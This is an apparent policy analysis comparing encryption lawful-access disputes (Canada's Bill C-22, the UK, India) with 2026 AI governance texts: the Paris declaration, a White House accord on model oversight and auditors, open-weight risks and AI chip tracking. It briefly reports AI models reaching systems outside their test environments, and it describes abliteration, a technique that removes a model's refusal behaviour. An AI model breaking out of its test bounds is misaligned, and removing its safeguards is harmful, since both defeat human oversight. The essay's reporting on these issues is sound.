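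Metadata became the larger dispute in the Senate. Global News reported that some companies, including Signal, told members of Parliament that they do not routinely log users' IP addresses and locations. A duty to retain such records would make these companies collect data they had chosen not to have, even if their encryption were left unchanged. Senators on the national security committee defeated an amendment that would have limited retention to what companies already collect, and a motion to reopen the question failed in a 6–6 tie. The law professor Michael Geist, who opposes the bill's surveillance provisions, reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) that a senior police officer told senators it "becomes problematic" when a company claims that collection does not fit its business model.

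The committee passed three amendments over the objection of the bill's sponsor. One added an annual report on the use of orders for subscriber information. The other two changed Part 2. They required every obligation to be necessary and proportionate, and they widened the definition of a systemic vulnerability so that the risk no longer had to be based on recognised technical standards. The new definition kept the exclusion for people under a warrant.

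On 3 December 2026 Senator Yuen Pau Woo tried to close that gap with an amendment. It would have barred anyone from using Part 2 to make a company decrypt information, or bypass, remove or weaken end-to-end encryption or any other safeguard on data. The ban on bypassing would have covered copying Alice's messages before they were encrypted. Senators defeated the amendment 49 to 13, then passed the bill 58 to 6 and returned it to the Commons, which must decide whether to accept their changes.

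Tony Dean, who opposed Woo's amendment, told the Senate both that it would erode police powers and that it was unnecessary because the bill does not affect end-to-end encryption. Another senator asked how it could be both. Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can," which became the title of Geist (2026). If the bill really does not affect encryption, the amendment would not have reduced police powers.

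Supporters also pointed out that the decryption clause in Bill C-22 copies CALEA, the American wiretap law of 1994. Geist replied that CALEA exempts messaging services and the bill does not. This difference matters more than the shared wording, because the American clause limits the duties of telephone companies, while the Canadian one has to protect apps that Congress never put under those duties.

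*Bill C-22’s Groundhog Day* (Geist, 2026) reports that Signal's vice-president Udbhav Tiwari said in May that the company "would rather pull out of the country" than compromise its privacy promises. He told a Commons committee the same in June, according to iPhone in Canada's *Signal Calls Bill C-22 a Human Rights Violation* (2026). In a reply to technology companies in general, Anandasangaree said they were misreading the safeguards. His officials had told him that large providers already met similar requirements elsewhere and that penalties would run from $50,000 to $250,000 per violation, possibly every day.

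Signal's threat to leave Canada is credible. It has no advertising business there to lose, and Apple had already withdrawn a feature from the much larger British market. In 2023, Canadian ministers played down Meta's warnings about the Online News Act, and Meta then blocked news on its Canadian services. But Signal has said it would leave if forced to choose, and passing the bill would not by itself force that choice. The minister would first have to issue an order, or the cabinet would have to make messaging apps core providers.

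### India's tracing rule and the advice of 2024

In February 2021, India's government required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or an authorised official ordered it. WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court that May. It argued that it could not know in advance which message it would be asked about, so it would have to be able to trace every message. In 2024, it told the court that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption.

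After the Salt Typhoon intrusions, which the United States attributed to China, the American cyber security agency told senior officials and politicians in December 2024 to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, and named Signal as an example. Agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand joined their American counterparts in urging telephone companies to encrypt traffic end to end wherever possible. Signal uses the kind of encryption that the ministers had complained about in 2020, but they had also praised strong encryption, so the new advice was not a formal reversal.

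### How much the statement caused

Most of these measures had begun before October 2020. The British power dates from 2016, and India published a draft of its tracing rule in December 2018. Dean told the Canadian Senate that police had wanted a lawful access framework for more than two decades. Meta announced its encryption plan in 2019 and carried it out against the ministers' wishes.

Apple's scanning plan is the company action most likely to have been influenced by the statement. It came ten months later and would have searched for the material that most concerned the ministers. But the timing is weak evidence, because the governments had been pressing the industry on child abuse since at least 2018. The ministers' figures were also about Messenger, whereas Apple proposed to scan photographs as they were uploaded for storage. Apple later dropped the plan, so any effect the statement had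 on it was temporary.

Government pressure may also have slowed Meta's rollout of end-to-end encryption. If Meta expected ministers to blame it for lost reports, it had a reason to spend longer on other ways of catching abusers. But the 2019 letter, NCMEC's forecast and the difficulty of the engineering were also reasons for delay, and there is no good way to tell how much the statement contributed.

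The British case is the strongest evidence against the idea that the statement committed anyone to anything. Its signatories had agreed that companies should provide access to data, but not which governments should get it or whose data it should cover. When the United Kingdom demanded access to everyone's data, the United States treated the demand as an intrusion. In May 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees also objected to the Canadian bill, warning that it would harm American security and invite similar demands from other countries.

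Canada offers some evidence that the alliance matters in another way. Public Safety Canada told its minister that all the other Five Eyes countries already had such powers and that Canada was "the outlier". The officials were appealing to their allies' laws, several of them passed long before 2020, and a government can make that argument without signing a joint statement.

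## Joint government demands on the design of AI systems

In 2026 several of the governments behind the 2020 encryption statement signed joint texts on artificial intelligence. How closely these resemble the earlier statement depends on who is making the request, what a company would have to change in its product, whether it could do so without harming other users, who would check the change, and what would happen if the company refused. In 2020 the ministers asked for a change that most specialists thought would weaken everybody's security, appointed nobody to check the result, and threatened no penalty.

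### The Five Eyes texts of June and August 2026

In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a call to action to the boards and executives of organisations that hackers might attack. They warned that frontier models, the most capable AI systems, would transform both hacking and defence within months, and they listed five precautions: cutting unnecessary connections, installing security updates faster, dealing with unsupported systems, restricting access and rehearsing for a breach. The line that "secure-by-design" must become standard practice and the closing appeal to industry leaders, "including vendors", could be read as requests to software makers. But the agencies did not tell AI developers how to build a model, so this was security advice rather than a design demand.

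The agencies also need the developers' cooperation. New Zealand's NCSC reported in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* that it was already using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks.

The security ministers of the five countries, whose earlier meetings had produced the encryption demands of 2018 and 2019, met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026), they promised to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cyber security. They wanted to use the companies' products, whereas the encryption demands had sought access to customers' messages. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, hosted the meeting and explained the urgency to reporters. Burke (2026), in *Transcript*, said the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it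 had fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours.

The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model "may require additional government scrutiny", but they named none and did not describe the scrutiny. Their position on encryption was roughly the same in Ottawa in 2017, a year before they asked for lawful access and warned of legislation. They may go on to make similar demands about AI, though a single precedent is weak evidence.

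The word "encryption" does not appear in the communiqué. In its conclusion, separate from the passage on AI, the ministers recognised that "private and secure communication technologies" protect privacy, then reaffirmed that lawful access to data "remains essential". They committed to working with industry to ensure that "these capabilities are maintained". The British government also used the verb "maintain" in November to defend its notice to Apple. The ministers were therefore still making the 2020 demand in 2026, in vaguer terms, and had not extended it to AI.

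### The Paris declaration

The text that governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November does contain a design commitment. Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Of the seven governments that issued the 2020 statement, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan signed. The United States, Australia, New Zealand and India are not listed. Google and Meta are not listed either.

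The list of signatories was still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted the day before the Dutch version, leaves out the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society signatories. Only the Dutch version lists "verification" among the matters that need immediate results, so the word was probably a late addition.

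The developers committed to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can halt any model they run, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. Unlike the ministers' 2020 statement, which gave engineers nothing to test, this commitment can be checked, because a company can demonstrate that it can halt a model and an outsider can time how long it takes.

A shutdown can harm other users, because everyone who relies on the model loses it at once, and an intruder who gained control of the mechanism could cause the same outage deliberately. But it does not expose what anyone has written, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can already switch them off. The developers were promising to make that existing ability reliable, while the ministers in 2020 wanted companies to create a way to read messages that end-to-end encryption is designed to keep private.

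The provisions on checking are looser. The signatories as a group promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The developers themselves promised only to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which a company could probably satisfy without changing what it does. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. A company that dislikes the terms can decline to sign, so a standoff like the one in 2019, when Facebook publicly refused three governments, is very unlikely.

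### The American accord

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, President Trump had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. The accord involved only one government, but it is more specific than the Paris text about who carries out checks.

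*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the accord. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other people's computer systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the tests they were meant to stay within.

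The signatories set no dates in September, but did so on 3 December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committees is less firm. The companies "will aim to" have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

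In the new year it should be possible to check whether each company has an auditor. Nothing in the encryption statement was that easy to check. Appointing an auditor only begins the audit, however, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are also "internal", so an auditor may end up judging a company by rules the company wrote.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets it as industry self-regulation that Washington has made official. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

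OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris declaration and the accord, probably because neither text required them to give up something they sell. Lawful access would have broken WhatsApp's promise to its users that nobody else can read their messages, but AI developers don't promise that their models will be unsupervised. They also had their own reasons to want better controls after a summer of break-ins, and a voluntary agreement may delay a compulsory one.

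### Hosted and open-weight models

The companies' willingness also has a technical basis. A company running a chatbot can usually read what users type, because the model needs readable text to work on. In this respect it resembles a messaging service that holds its customers' keys, whereas the 2020 dispute was about services that do not hold them. The company can also change the model overnight for every user.

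A government that wants a hosted model to refuse to give instructions for making a weapon therefore does not need a backdoor. Developers may be right to object that a safeguard works badly, costs too much or blocks legitimate research, but they cannot argue, as the cryptographers did in 2020, that the request contradicts the design of the product. Some operators, however, process requests inside sealed hardware that they cannot inspect. If that became normal, much of the encryption argument would apply again, at least to demands to read users' conversations.

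The critics' political objections apply to AI models better than their technical ones do. Opponents of client-side scanning feared that governments would quietly widen the search, and governments could widen the restrictions on a hosted model in the same way. The controls that stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent could also stop it from discussing a banned political movement, and users would see only a refusal. Independent evaluation would help if evaluators checked for such restrictions, but the Paris signatories were mainly concerned with dangerous misuse and models that escape human control.

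Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once a user has the files on her own computer, the developer cannot read her questions, correct the model or take it back, and she can undo its training. The Paris signatories mention "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request and edits the parameters to suppress it. The developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but they promised no particular measure. The shutdown commitment does not cover downloaded copies, since it applies only to operations "within their control".

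Governments faced much the same problem with published encryption software in the 1990s. Senator Leahy's objection to the Clipper Chip also applies to open-weight models, because a capable attacker has no reason to choose a model with its safeguards intact. A joint demand on open-weight developers would also have to reach developers outside the group. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, and neither version of the Paris list includes China or a Chinese company.

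The parallel with encryption is weaker in two respects. The largest AI models need expensive chips, whereas encryption software runs on any phone. Newer models also soon overtake them, while an old version of encryption software still protects its user well. Governments can therefore still act on the hardware and before a developer publishes a model, for instance by asking for tests.

### Location checks and shut-off in AI chips

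In the dispute over AI hardware, the participants themselves draw the comparison with encryption. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to get round the rules. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would make the chips easier to trace. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require some way of verifying whether an exported chip had gone to a forbidden destination. The options include location signals and periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a buyer who can predict an inspection will move the evidence beforehand. This seems right. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the measure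 in the annual defence bill.

The toughest option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). A smuggler could fake a reported address, so one approach is to time the chip's replies. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The method fails if anyone can copy the key out of the chip, because a smuggler could then have a computer in Singapore reply in the chip's place.

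Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, attacked such proposals in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", similar to Facebook's wording in 2019, and cited the Clipper Chip as a historical lesson. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compared the company's stance to Apple's refusal to help the FBI with the San Bernardino phone.

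Nvidia was also addressing a Chinese regulator, which had just summoned the company over suspected backdoors, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* adds that the regulator was worried about "tracking and positioning" in the H20, a chip Washington had recently allowed the company to sell in China, and that Nvidia published its reply in both Chinese and English. Chinese officials feared that Nvidia's chips could already reveal their location, as American legislators wanted them to. The 2020 signatories never said which governments should have access to whose messages, but a company selling the same chip to rival powers has to face that question from the start.

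The Clipper comparison is a good argument against a remote shut-off. As with Clipper, someone would have to hold a key and guard it for as long as the chips remained in use. Anyone who stole the key could disable equipment in many countries at once. Nvidia points out that its processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

A location check is much less like Clipper. It reveals roughly where a chip is, which a buyer may reasonably want to keep private, but it does not open the buyer's data or let anyone stop the machine. The March text requires verifying where chips have gone, which a company can do without any power to turn them off. Nvidia's essay conflates location checks with that power. It is also slightly inaccurate in saying that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with Clipper's software. The flaw Blaze demonstrated helped the chip's own user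 escape government access. This suggests that smugglers might defeat a location check, which is a reason to doubt its usefulness more than its safety.

Some supporters of chip controls prefer to compare them to the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone. NVIDIA replies that the phone's owner chooses to use that feature and controls it. The distinction is fair, because a location check on an exported chip would serve the American government, possibly against the buyer's wishes.

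The feasibility of chip tracking is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so the only evidence for the claim is the account of a congressman promoting the bill. Still, the industry's warning deserves less deference than the one about encryption. Independent cryptographers made the case about encryption in detail over two decades, while the objection to chip tracking comes from a trade association whose members would bear the cost.

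Nvidia has since moved some way towards the legislators' position. On 30 November, in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress, it announced expanded export control programmes, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. This makes the customer responsible for verification and leaves open whether the chip itself should have to report its location.
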